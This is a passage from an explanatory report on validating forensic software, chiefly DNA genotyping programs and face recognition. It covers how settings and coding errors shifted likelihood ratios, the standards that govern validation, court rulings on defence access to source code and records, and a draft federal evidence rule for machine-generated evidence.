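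Developmental validation, done by the developer, shows that the program can work when its settings suit the data. Internal validation, done by the laboratory, shows whether the program works there too and for what range of samples it performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, in which judges excluded results because the samples fell outside that range.

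In the New York case against Oral Hillary, STRmix and TrueAllele gave conflicting results, and the jury could not hear the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not internally validated the software. The laboratory had approval to generate data for TrueAllele but not for STRmix. Prosecutors sent the police laboratory's data to ESR, a New Zealand institute that had validated STRmix only on data from its own laboratory.

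John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, admitted at the hearing that he had taken the missing settings from sources he considered reliable. The stutter data he received from New York "did not serve the purpose", but he used them anyway. He testified that he had set the drop-in rate to zero because the laboratory had no figure for it. A higher rate would have helped Hillary, since the program could then have treated a peak that fitted him as a stray. In a later affidavit, Buckleton said the rate rested partly on his own group's experience. He called all this the next best practice and said the program tolerates slight inaccuracies in its settings, which may be true, though nobody had tested it on this laboratory's data.

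Judge Catena (2016), in *Decision & Order*, found that STRmix was generally accepted and that its developers had validated it, but excluded the result. Prosecutors had argued that the police laboratory needed no approval because it had not run the program. Catena replied that this played down the importance of the raw data. The prosecutors then complained that they had been unable to present evidence on the issue. In its second *Decision and Order* (2016), the court noted that it had twice questioned them directly about internal validation.

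PCAST (2017) reports that Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, told the council that empirical testing was unnecessary because his likelihood ratios could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed because any such program relies on assumptions about DNA profiles that may be false. Perlin's company, Cybergenetics (2025), also says that advanced software needs no laboratory calibration or settings. Even if that is true, the laboratory still has to show that its staff and instruments produce data the program can handle.

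Pooled STRmix results from 31 laboratories are a stronger argument for relying on tests done elsewhere. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes the program's performance as consistent across kits and instruments. But those results came from laboratories that had validated STRmix internally, so they don't show that a laboratory can skip that check.

### How far settings can move a result

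Most laboratories set the software to ignore peaks below a certain height, called the analytical threshold and measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu). In the Hillary dispute, Cybergenetics, which makes the competing program TrueAllele, says that STRmix excluded Hillary at 30 rfu and at most other thresholds, but not at 50. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), the STRmix developers' reply to critics, also gives TrueAllele's much lower threshold as a plausible reason for any difference in results.

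The best evidence on this question comes from a case in William Thompson's 2023 paper, *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*. A bag was tested for the DNA of a man accused of drug possession in California. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 1/24, and TrueAllele gave between 1/1.2 million and 1/16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Both results favour the hypothesis that he did not contribute DNA to the sample. Thompson advised the prosecution, which tried to keep the evidence out. The hearing ended without a ruling, and the prosecutor later dropped the more serious charge.

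The programs' results counted against his having contributed, but differed in strength by a factor of at least 50,000. If the odds that he had contributed were even beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 1/24 would leave a 4% chance that he did, and a ratio of 1/1.2 million would leave less than one in a million.

Each program's developers then reran STRmix on the sample. In a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) explain that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix had used only 24 because the laboratory's threshold was 40 rfu.

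| Run | Threshold | Contributors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, case report | 40 rfu | 2 | 1/24 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 90 rfu | 2 | 1/3.35 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 20 rfu | 2 | 1/30.5 million |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 10 rfu | 2 | 1/4.8 million |
| STRmix, rerun by its developers | 25 rfu | 2 | 1/125,000 |
| STRmix, rerun by its developers | 25 rfu | 3 | 1/20 |
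| STRmix, rerun by its developers | 10 rfu | 3 | 1/4 |

Changing only the peak-height threshold changed the likelihood ratio about nine-million-fold. The ratio was weaker at 10 rfu, with 54 peaks, than at 20 rfu, with 38 peaks, although Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data gives more information. Adding a third contributor at 25 rfu weakened the ratio about 6,000-fold. The reruns at 25 rfu used generic settings, and the developers say they are not of casework quality.

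Thompson recommends that analysts working on low-level samples repeat the analysis with other thresholds and plausible numbers of contributors, and report any large differences. The STRmix developers object that this invites "LR shopping", or rerunning the program until a convenient answer appears. They add that reruns on the evidence cannot show which answer is right, because nobody knows the true answer. They cite Charles Berger's analogy that when two weather forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, and we need the forecasters' track records to know whom to believe.

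A laboratory should disclose how sensitive a result is to its settings, even though the developers are right that only samples with known contributors can show which threshold works best, and that settings should be fixed in advance. A ratio that changes by a factor of thousands with one debatable choice deserves less confidence than a stable one, and a jury given a single number cannot tell which kind it has. The laboratory can report the run that its written procedure requires as its main result, then list every other run with its settings. An analyst who tried different settings to get a preferred result would leave a record of it in the log.

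The record should also show which number the laboratory reported. STRmix can give a best estimate of the likelihood ratio and a lower bound that allows for uncertainty in the calculation. In the California case, the analyst reported only the lower bound. Reporting the lower bound is cautious when the ratio incriminates someone, but when the ratio is below 1, it overstates the evidence of exclusion. The developers say the program gives users no upper bound and that they are considering adding one.

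### Results under the defence's hypotheses

The prosecution's laboratory usually writes both of the hypotheses behind a likelihood ratio. It often has to guess the defence's hypothesis, because a defendant need not explain anything before trial. If the laboratory assumes the alternative source is an unrelated stranger and the defence blames the defendant's brother, the reported ratio does not compare the prosecution's account with the defence's.

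Suppose a laboratory recovers a partial profile from one person, readable at five points, and that the pair of alleles at each point occurs in 1 in 20 unrelated people. A match with the defendant gives a ratio of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, against an unrelated stranger. For a full brother, the chance of having the same two alleles at one point is:

P(brother matches) = (1 + p + q + 2pq) / 4

p and q are the frequencies of the two alleles. If they are equally common, each has a frequency of about 0.158, and the chance is about 34%. The ratio against a brother is then about 2.9⁵, or 215. Both calculations are correct, but a jury that hears only the first would think the evidence against the defence's actual explanation is 15,000 times stronger than it is.

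The number of contributors raises the same problem. The STRmix developers say that adding a contributor generally moves a ratio closer to 1, so it would usually weaken an incriminating result. Where the number is uncertain, the defence should see the ratio for each plausible number. STRmix can also calculate a single ratio that covers two consecutive numbers of contributors. In the California sample, doing this for two and three contributors gave 1/17,000, which was much closer to the two-person result than to the three-person result because two people explained the peaks better.

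Laboratories can prepare for such requests when they validate a tool. Signature Science (2025), a forensic laboratory, had to revise its guidelines after casework comparisons gave unintuitive results that family relationships might explain. When it upgraded STRmix, it tested the likelihood ratios the program gives for relatives.

The developers warn that four runs, each with a best estimate and two bounds, would give a court twelve numbers. The laboratory can avoid this by putting the full list in the case file and giving the jury the result under the prosecution's hypothesis and the hypothesis the defence relies on.

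### Tracing a coding error

In December 2014, staff at Queensland Health reported a problem with one case to Forensic Science South Australia, which used STRmix. The developers found a coding error, issued a fix within a week and told all their customers. The press reported the error in 2015. According to STRmix (2016), it affected only mixtures that analysts had assigned to three or four people, and only when the prosecution's hypothesis included an assumed contributor (such as a victim), the suspect and at least one unknown person. The profile also had to allow the unknown person to have the same alleles as the assumed contributor. This usually happened when the analyst had assumed more contributors than the peaks required. The developers could reproduce the error by overestimating the number of contributors, but they had not specifically tested this combination of conditions before release.

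Two laboratories then searched their past work for calculations that met these conditions.

| Laboratory | Calculations or profiles searched | Identified for review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic Science South Australia | About 17,000 | 15 | Ratios moved in the defendant's favour; reissued five statements |
| ESR, New Zealand | About 3,700 | 7 | Two dropped a level on the verbal scale of strength; reissued no statements |

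Most changes were small. The largest change in the reissued statements reduced the likelihood ratio from about 12.6 million to 500,000, which is still strong evidence. Another reduced it from 2 to 1, so the DNA no longer supported either side. STRmix's statement reports no known false inclusions, but its counts come from the developers and their users, and it gives no counts for Queensland, where the error came to light.

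A laboratory can do such a search only if it has recorded the version, the number of contributors and both hypotheses for every run. With only paper case files, someone would have had to read about 17,000 calculations to find 15.

STRmix now publishes a list of coding faults, which is unusually useful to defence lawyers. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, counts fifteen that acted on the reported ratio. Some of them show why small details belong in the case record:

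- Versions before 2.3.07 calculated the random seed, the number that starts the simulation, by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every calculation used the same seed. A laboratory that repeated a run during that hour to check its stability would probably have got the same answer twice for no good reason. The time in the log is the only sign of it.
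- In versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, settings could change unexpectedly, including the one for genetic diversity in the population. The report printed the value that the program had used, so a reviewer could compare it with the laboratory's approved value.
- Versions 2.0 and 2.4 to 2.7.0 could give a wrong ratio if a run exceeded 2,147,483,647 steps, the largest number that the program could store for this count. Somebody reading New York City's instructions for "STRmix 2.7" therefore needs to know whether the laboratory runs 2.7.0 or a later release.

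The developers had fixed the last of these faults in the 2.3 series, then accidentally undid the fix while making the code more efficient. A laboratory that read only the list of intended changes would have had no warning.

### When an update calls for new tests

Laboratories need a rule for updates, because fully testing every release would take too long, but without any new tests they would be relying on results from older software. Many therefore run older versions. STRmix released its latest version in fall 2025, according to its *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, while New York City's 2026 instructions are for version 2.7.

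The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), known as ASB 018, requires US DNA laboratories that adopt it to assess any change to the software, computers or earlier laboratory steps that might affect a result. The laboratory must then carry out a full validation, do a smaller performance check that runs the same data on both versions, or record why neither is necessary. A new version number alone does not trigger new tests. The laboratory decides from the developer's list of documented changes, so it can miss a fault that returns by accident.

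Averages can also make an update look harmless. For version 2.4.08, STRmix described the changes from one correction as small, but the largest change in its trial took a ratio from 114 to 0.2, from supporting a link to weakly opposing one. A performance check should therefore report the largest changes and whether any ratio crossed 1. Defendants in past cases that share features with the most affected results should also be told about the changes.

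The amount of testing can differ within one laboratory. The San Diego Police Department's *STRmix v2.6 validation and performance check* (2019) divides the upgrade by DNA kit, because some kits needed more changes than others. A lawyer should check that the kit used in the case was tested.

A developer's update to a face search or voice comparison tool may replace the whole model, and similarity scores from the old and new models may not be comparable. The police then need a new threshold and new error rates, so checking that the software still runs is not enough.

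### What existing standards require

ASB 018 has the most detailed requirements. The developer and the laboratory must both test accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, meaning how much the ratio varies between repeated runs. The tests must include poor samples and cover the range of casework, and the laboratory must test the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. The laboratory must also check its settings on data not used to choose them, keep its validation records and have a way of recording the settings for each run. The standard recommends recording everything a user can change, so that a third party can get the same or similar output. It notes that identical output generally requires the same random seed.

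ASB 018 sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum error rate, and it does not require a laboratory to publish its validation or give the defence raw results. The laboratory's own technical leader decides whether it conforms. The standard only advises laboratories to review validations they have already done, and a commenter on the 2018 draft objected that it was not retroactive. Adoption is uneven. A Texas state laboratory put the standard into effect in October 2023, but its documentation provisions only in May 2025, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*.

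Jin and colleagues examined five public validation reports to see what the standard's wording permits. They found that all five could count as compliant, then compared them with the standard's apparent goals. None set limits on the software's use based on failures in testing, and the reports left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The researchers blame undefined terms and requirements that laboratories merely "address" or "consider" a topic. Five reports may not be typical, and one of the researchers, Dan Krane, testified for Hillary, but even one compliant report with these gaps would show that the standard allows them. Yet in *U.S. v. Anderson*, the judge counted compliance with this standard and with the SWGDAM guidelines in favour of admitting the evidence.

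The FBI-backed Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM) published its *Guidelines for the Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* in 2015. They cover control of the system, tests by the developer and the laboratory, and changes to the software. They call for thorough internal tests of complex mixtures and low-level contributors, because such tests help define the software's limits. But the UK government's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation* describes the guidelines as "very general in nature", and they leave a laboratory wide discretion over what to test and record. In early 2025, SWGDAM invited comments on a more specific module with minimum requirements for internal validation.

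ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic science, with parts on collecting items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The last three appeared in 2025. Its approach to interpretation is to weigh findings against competing hypotheses, which supports a request for results under the defence's hypothesis. Because the standard has to apply to every forensic discipline, it does not specify records particular to software, such as random seeds, bug lists or the candidates returned by a face search.

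*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained machine-learning model. A card gives the model's version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, and known limitations, with results for separate groups and combinations of groups. That covers most of the records about the tool and would suit face, voice and deepfake software, whose vendors have no equivalent of ASB 018. A card does not include raw results, analysis code or a history of bugs, and it describes the developer's model, not a police force's installation of it. It also has no information about the individual case, so the force would still have to keep the inputs, settings, candidates and logs itself.

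## Who ran the tests, and whether the defence can check them

The people who know a forensic AI tool best usually work for the company that sells it or for a laboratory that uses it, and they run most of the tests. Their results may be sound, but a defence lawyer who has only a favourable validation study needs to know who chose the samples, who decided what to publish and whether an outsider could repeat the work.

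### Developers who test their own tools

NIST scientists who reviewed DNA software in 2021 listed eight validation studies of TrueAllele. Abebe and colleagues found that Mark Perlin, Cybergenetics' chief executive, had co-written seven of them, and that the researchers behind the eighth had thanked him and two of his employees for their guidance. Cybergenetics, police laboratories or both had carried out all 36 studies that the New Jersey Appellate Division considered in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those.

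A developer that tests its own program can mislead readers without falsifying any results. Suppose a program has a false positive rate of 1%, and its developer runs five studies of 100 different-source comparisons each. Each study has about a 37% chance of finding no errors, so the chance that at least one finds none is about 90%. If the developer publishes only that study and sets the others aside as preliminary, every number in the paper is true, but readers get the wrong impression of the program's error rate. An independent tester could do the same thing but has less reason to.

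Perlin told the New Jersey court that more than thirty studies and publications supported TrueAllele, that he had published its method long ago, and that people could test the program online without buying it. Anonymous scientists had also reviewed the journal papers, many of which disclose his conflict of interest. This counts in the program's favour, but peer reviewers normally judge a paper without rerunning the program, and they can't see a study that the developer never submitted.

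There is also a decent argument for involving developers, because an outsider who sets up a DNA program badly will get bad results and may blame the program, and the developer is the person most likely to notice the mistake. PCAST accepted that developers should evaluate their own methods, and objected only when no other group had done so. But a developer can train the testers and check their settings without choosing the samples, analysing the results or approving the paper. The argument is also weaker when a vendor doesn't let anyone else test its tool. Abebe and colleagues report that some vendors refuse research licences to academics while telling judges that peer review supports their tools.

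The New Jersey judges noted that police laboratories also have an interest in a program's continued use. Defence experts have a stake in the results too, since the defence pays them. An evaluation should therefore name the people who designed, paid for, ran and analysed each test, state whether the vendor could delay or block publication, and list any tests the researchers left out. If it also includes the raw results, a reader can check the error rates, whoever did the work.

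### What public defenders run into

Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed 13 public defenders and four specialists who help them. The researchers recruited through a defence lawyers' mailing list and their own contacts, so the participants probably know more about these tools, and distrust them more, than the average defender. The study did not include prosecutors, judges, laboratory staff or vendors, and confidentiality often kept participants from describing particular cases. The interviews are good evidence that certain obstacles exist, but they don't reliably show how common each one is.

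Some lawyers never learned that police had used a tool. Several participants believed that officers were deliberately hiding face searches and disclosing only an eyewitness identification. DNA reports can also omit the software used, even when nobody intends to hide it. One lawyer's local laboratory had started using probabilistic genotyping without naming it in its reports, and the lawyer heard about the change from a DNA expert. The form of the statistic is a clue, because a traditional report gives the chance that a random person would have the same DNA profile, while the software gives a likelihood ratio.

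When lawyers did know about a tool, the records were often missing. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another described a police force that required officers to keep a screenshot of only the first eight of about 200 candidates the system returned. Published tests did not make up for the missing records. One defender had found no study of a widely used gunshot detector in big cities with tall buildings and loud traffic, and another thought that developers tested DNA software on simpler mixtures than laboratories usually receive.

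Participants also said that laboratories used DNA software to test only the prosecution's hypotheses. A defence lawyer can ask for another run, but some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests or sought their permission first, which reveals the defence's strategy. Two participants had no trouble with their local laboratory. One defender suggested that laboratories test several hypotheses without being asked.

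Companies and police claimed that source code, the program itself and even descriptions of how it works were trade secrets. When a company did allow access, its terms could make the access useless. One participant described a non-disclosure agreement that, read strictly, barred an expert from telling the court about any fault they found without the company's consent. Some material arrived just before trial, after the client had spent months in jail waiting for it.

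When lawyers overcame all this and a judge granted access or a hearing, the prosecutor or the company often withdrew the software result, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. A lawyer has to take a good offer for the client, but several participants had mixed feelings about winning this way because the next defendant learned nothing about the tool. These withdrawals and deals probably distort the legal record too. If prosecutors drop the evidence whenever a challenge becomes serious, most remaining rulings come from weaker challenges, and a vendor can truthfully say that courts nearly always admit its results.

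All the public defenders said they needed expert witnesses, partly because judges and jurors tended to assume that a machine must be objective. But most people who understand a tool work for its vendor or the government, and the few independent experts have too many cases. In one state, courts pay experts only after the work is finished, though the state has begun to let defenders request the money without prosecutors in the room, so that they don't have to reveal their plans.

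The court file in the New Jersey Supreme Court case *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026) contains more recent evidence of missing records. A trial judge had ordered prosecutors to hand over thirteen kinds of record about face searches in a murder case. The prosecutors produced four pages of search results and a letter in which the state police said they had no record of a request related to the case.

### Reading the code, running the program, reading the studies

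An expert who reads a program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, can find a step that nobody disclosed. New York City's medical examiner's office developed a DNA program called the Forensic Statistical Tool and used it in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. After a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code, Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, found that the program did not follow the method described in the validation studies.

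DNA software generally calculates a likelihood ratio at each location on the DNA and multiplies the ratios together. Without its users' knowledge, the New York program left out any location where the population frequencies of the alleles added up to more than 0.97. In *Seeking the Source*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues found no notice of this to users and no sign of it in the program's publications or validation materials.

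A location where a mixture contains nearly every common allele is usually weak evidence, because almost anyone would fit. But if the suspect has one of the rare alleles that the mixture lacks, the location counts in his favour, and leaving it out removes that evidence. If the other locations give a combined likelihood ratio of 500 and this one gives 0.1, the full result is 50, but the program would report 500. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the *Pickett* court that the function that dropped such locations tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, and that its discovery had led to the reversal of a conviction. The programmers may have added the function after a validation study, in which case the published error rates were for a version without it.

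Abebe and colleagues explain that a reviewer can read the code to check whether it carries out the intended model, but has to run the program to measure its error rates. For example, someone who read the New York code could see that it dropped locations. To learn how often this gave innocent people a ratio above 1, they would have to test the program on samples with known contributors.

Code review is also slow. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. Welton replies in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (2024) that line counts exaggerate the work, because many lines are blank, repeated or irrelevant and a lawyer does not need to find every fault. Still, he cites a defendant who needed $15,000 to have TrueAllele's code reviewed, and advises public defenders not to request code by default.

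Code review is least useful for machine learning. A face recognition model learns which patterns to compare from its training images, so an expert could read all the code and still not know why the software gave the defendant a high score. Welton makes the same point about a Pennsylvania assault case in which prosecutors relied on a ShotSpotter gunshot report. Error rates would probably have helped that defendant more than the code.

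| Access | What the defence can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Published studies | How often the tool erred on the testers' samples | How it does on other samples or versions, and what unpublished tests found |
| Running the program | Error rates on samples like the evidence, and how far a setting or hypothesis changes the result | Why the errors happen, and whether there are faults that the chosen samples do not trigger |
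| Source code | Undisclosed steps, coding mistakes and faults in rarely used parts of the program | How often the tool errs, and most of what a machine-learning model has learned |

The best reason to read a program's code as well as run it is that running it can miss rare faults. The Alcotest 7110 breath machine normally takes two breaths and asks for a third if the readings disagree too much. The program should then have used all the readings, but Bellovin and colleagues describe a programming error that made it ignore a low reading from the second breath. Up to 5% of drivers might give a third breath, and a tester who checked only pairs of breaths that agreed would never have triggered the error.

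Sometimes testing finds the fault first. Prosecutors in *Pickett* argued that testing, not code review, had exposed the coding errors in STRmix, and the judges accepted this, although elsewhere in their opinion they credited a forced review of the code. The 2014 error supports the prosecutors, because laboratory staff in Queensland noticed it while using the program on casework, not while reading its code. It affected 60 cases, and according to Heimdahl and Matthews, 24 of them needed new likelihood ratios.

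A lawyer should usually start with the published studies, which cost nothing and are available before a plea. The lawyer should then ask to run the program, particularly for face, voice and gunshot tools. Requesting the code makes most sense for DNA software, whose programmers wrote the statistical rules themselves. The lawyer should also check which version each study tested. The TrueAllele version in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited, according to Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief.

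### The fight over TrueAllele's code

In April 2017, two police officers saw two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers arrested Corey Pickett a few blocks away. Traditional analysis identified him as the main source of DNA on a ski mask that police found along his escape route. The DNA from the guns was unsuitable for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's TrueAllele software linked Pickett to a revolver and did not link his co-defendant to any sample.

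New Jersey had never admitted TrueAllele evidence, so the judge held a *Frye* hearing, at which Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and development records. The trial judge refused. In February 2021, the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that ruling and held that a defendant can see the code of novel DNA software under a protective order, along with records of its testing, design, bugs and changes. The defendant must first show a "particularized need". Judges decide this by weighing four matters:

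- whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

The appeal judges reasoned that *Frye* requires acceptance in every relevant field, including computer science. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether the code correctly carried out the published method, and the validation studies had not covered this. New York's program had also passed validation studies. The judges added that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to keep relevant facts from a defendant. If the code had serious errors, it was better to find them at the hearing than after a conviction.

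By then, eighteen other courts had rejected requests for independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges traced much of this to *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling. The *Foley* court relied on two peer-reviewed studies without mentioning that Perlin, the program's developer, had co-written both. Later courts cited *Foley* without further scrutiny, creating what the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards". The *Foley* court was right that scientists can measure a program's reliability without seeing its code, but the tests need to be independent, and neither study was.

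New York's highest court held in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) that the constitutional right to confront witnesses does not entitle a defendant to source code. According to Welton, courts have almost universally refused to apply that right to a machine's output, except where it contains a human operator's statements. The New Jersey judges relied on state discovery rules and the right to a fair trial, and left the confrontation question open. Lawyers in other states will probably do better arguing from discovery rules than from the right to confront witnesses, although New Jersey's discovery rules are unusually generous.

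New York's highest court was more helpful on independence. In *People v. Williams* (2020), which concerned the Forensic Statistical Tool, it criticised judges for treating a string of earlier rulings as proof that the tool was reliable. It said they should have looked for support from scientists with "no professional interest in its acceptance".

Under the New Jersey test, a defendant who cannot find or pay an expert will have trouble getting the material that an expert needs. Adams wrote a 24-page declaration that explained why he needed the code and what he would do with it. In a 2020 case about ballistics imaging software, *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court cancelled an order to produce the algorithms because the defence had offered nothing so concrete.

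### When a face search is only a lead

Prosecutors rarely offer a face search as evidence, so courts usually don't hold an admissibility hearing on it. According to a defender in Jin and Salehi's study, an officer gives the most likely candidate's name to a detective, who shows a witness six photos, including that person's. If the witness picks that photo, police make an arrest, and prosecutors rely on the witness at trial. The court then looks at how police ran the photo array but not at how the suspect came to be in it. The defender had asked judges to hold hearings on the searches anyway, and most refused.

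Treating the witness as an independent check on the software is a mistake, because an innocent suspect who looks enough like the culprit to cause a false match may also be misidentified by the witness.

Francisco Arteaga's case tested whether the defence could at least get the records. He became the prime suspect in a 2019 armed robbery of a phone shop in Hudson County after software matched his mugshot to grainy footage. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence and that Arteaga, who was from Queens, said he had never been to New Jersey.

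A trial judge refused Arteaga's request for records, and the New Jersey Appellate Division (2023) reversed the decision. It granted all thirteen items he requested, many of which appear in the earlier list of records. The items also included the source code, the software's results in NIST's tests, and its error rates, with a statement of whether they came from test or operational conditions. The judges found that Arteaga met the *Pickett* test because his list was specific and his expert had explained that nobody could judge the result without knowing the model, its training data and its performance on images like the one in the case.

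In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously narrowed that ruling in the Miles case. In its report on the decision, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counts at least eight wrongful arrests nationally after face recognition errors. Tybear Miles faces a murder charge over a shooting in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby footage and gave police his nickname and Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photo through a face search, which returned Miles among others. Four more people then viewed surveillance images, and some recognised Miles or the nickname, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

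Prosecutors argued that the search was only an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial, and that the informant alone would have led police to Miles. The court rejected this as a reason to withhold basic information. Discovery in New Jersey depends on whether material is relevant to the defence, so it does not matter whether prosecutors plan to show it to the jury. The justices said the records could help Miles undermine the identifications, criticise the investigation and suggest that someone else did it. In one of the two searches, Miles was only the eighth-closest of ten matches.

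The court therefore ordered prosecutors to identify the software and explain how they had used it. The order covers the manufacturer, version, database and operator, the original and edited photos, and "key metrics of performance", including public documents on error rates. The court reversed the trial judge's order to disclose source code, but left Miles free to ask again. The trial judge had copied the thirteen items from Arteaga's case without asking whether Miles needed them, and Miles's lawyer said he did not know whether the code would help.

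In a New Jersey case on face recognition, the justices rejected a fixed checklist for disclosure and tied their order to the facts. They added that the basic information at issue will, in most cases, be the minimum for a fair trial. EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), a statement from a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling more broadly, as a duty to disclose any use of face recognition in a criminal case.

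Neither ruling gives the defence an admissibility hearing. A lawyer can use the records to question the detective, point to other candidates or negotiate a plea, but no judge will decide whether the search was reliable. The order to hand over error rates also does little to help the defence if the vendor has never published any that fit the case. If prosecutors cannot find the records, as may happen with Miles, the trial judge has to choose a remedy without guidance from the Supreme Court.

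### Testing without giving away the code

Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that Cybergenetics offered Pickett's lawyers an inspection, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. It also reports that the company had let defence experts test its software in earlier cases and had provided code under protective orders.

| Subject | Cybergenetics' first offer | Defence proposal |
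|---|---|---|
| Notes | By hand only, and the expert gives them to the company | The expert can make notes and copy relevant lines of code into a report |
| Computer | Stand-alone, with no storage devices | Stand-alone and supplied by the company, with any software the expert needs |
| Who cannot take part | Developers of rival products and anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in one | Developers of rival products and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in one |
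| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million fine, and liability for all legal and financial consequences | Civil and criminal sanctions |

Cybergenetics later dropped the demand for the expert's notes but kept most of the other terms. Adams said he could not do a rigorous review without running the code or emailing specialists in biology and statistics, and he doubted any expert would accept all the liability. The ban on experts with a research interest in rival products could exclude many of the academics who understand this kind of software.

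The company's worry about theft is reasonable, and a court can address it with a protective order. The defence modelled its proposed order on one that an Illinois court had used for STRmix's code, and civil courts have protected trade secrets this way for years. Criminal Legal News quotes the New Jersey judges as saying that there "must be teeth to the protective order". Penalties for a breach could include contempt charges and suspension of a lawyer's licence, according to the Associated Press (2021).

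A protective order can disadvantage other defendants, however. Pickett's proposed order allowed the defence to use the material only in his case, so an expert who found a serious fault could not warn anyone else. The New York program's faults became widely known because ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained an order that released the program's code. A judge could protect other defendants and still keep the code secret by letting the expert publish a description of any fault and the conditions that trigger it.

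Research licences allow testing before anyone is charged. The vendor gives an outside team a working copy of the program, and the team runs it on its own samples without seeing the code. NIST's face recognition tests already work in much this way. A useful licence would let the researchers choose the samples and publish their results without the vendor's approval, though the vendor could see a draft to correct mistakes about settings. A vendor that offers such licences can respond to the criticism that only its own staff have tested the product. Outside access is also a factor in the draft of federal Rule 707.

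A licence doesn't help a defence office that has nobody to run the program. Abebe and colleagues want governments to pay for technical staff inside public defender offices, like those in the Legal Aid Society's Digital Forensics Unit in New York. Defenders in Jin and Salehi's study who had worked with such staff valued them highly, and one called the difference "night and day". Abebe and colleagues also propose that academics write signed statements about a tool's known weaknesses, which any defence lawyer could file in court. Each statement would have to name the version it covers and the evidence behind it, because the vendor will first reply that it has since fixed the problem.

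## What courts and legislators require

US rules of evidence put the burden of showing that a tool's output is reliable on whoever offers it in court, so a prosecutor without adequate test results has to find some or risk losing the evidence. The rules don't require the vendor to publish an evaluation.

### Rule 702 and the gap beside it

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

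The 2023 amendment wrote the existing "more likely than not" standard into the text of the rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. Suppose a laboratory has tested its DNA software on mixtures of up to three people, and the sample in the case contains DNA from four. A judge who treats this as a question of weight admits the result and lets the defence raise the problem in cross-examination. Under the amended rule, the judge must first decide whether the prosecution has shown that the method works on such a sample.

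In its note to the 2023 amendment, the committee said that judges assessing forensic evidence should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method is accurate. This is the closest that federal evidence law comes to requiring a validation study. But the rule sets no maximum error rate, so a judge could find a tool reliable even if it wrongly reports a match in one comparison out of 20.

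Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but software output can reach a jury without one. An officer who ran a face recognition program might describe the result without knowing how the program works. A party can also authenticate computer output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13). Authentication shows only that the output is what the party says it is, and the usual standard is low, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree.

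The hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people said out of court, probably doesn't help either, because it covers statements by people. As an extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

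### The revised draft of Rule 707

The committee's proposed solution is a new Rule 707. The version it published for comment in 2025, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, had two sentences. The first applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, and the second exempted basic scientific instruments. In May 2026 the committee settled on a longer working draft:

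| Part | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| (a) General rules | Applies to a product of artificial intelligence that comes without an expert but would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The side offering it must establish the same four things as under Rule 702. |
| (b) Establishing admissibility | That side must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof. |
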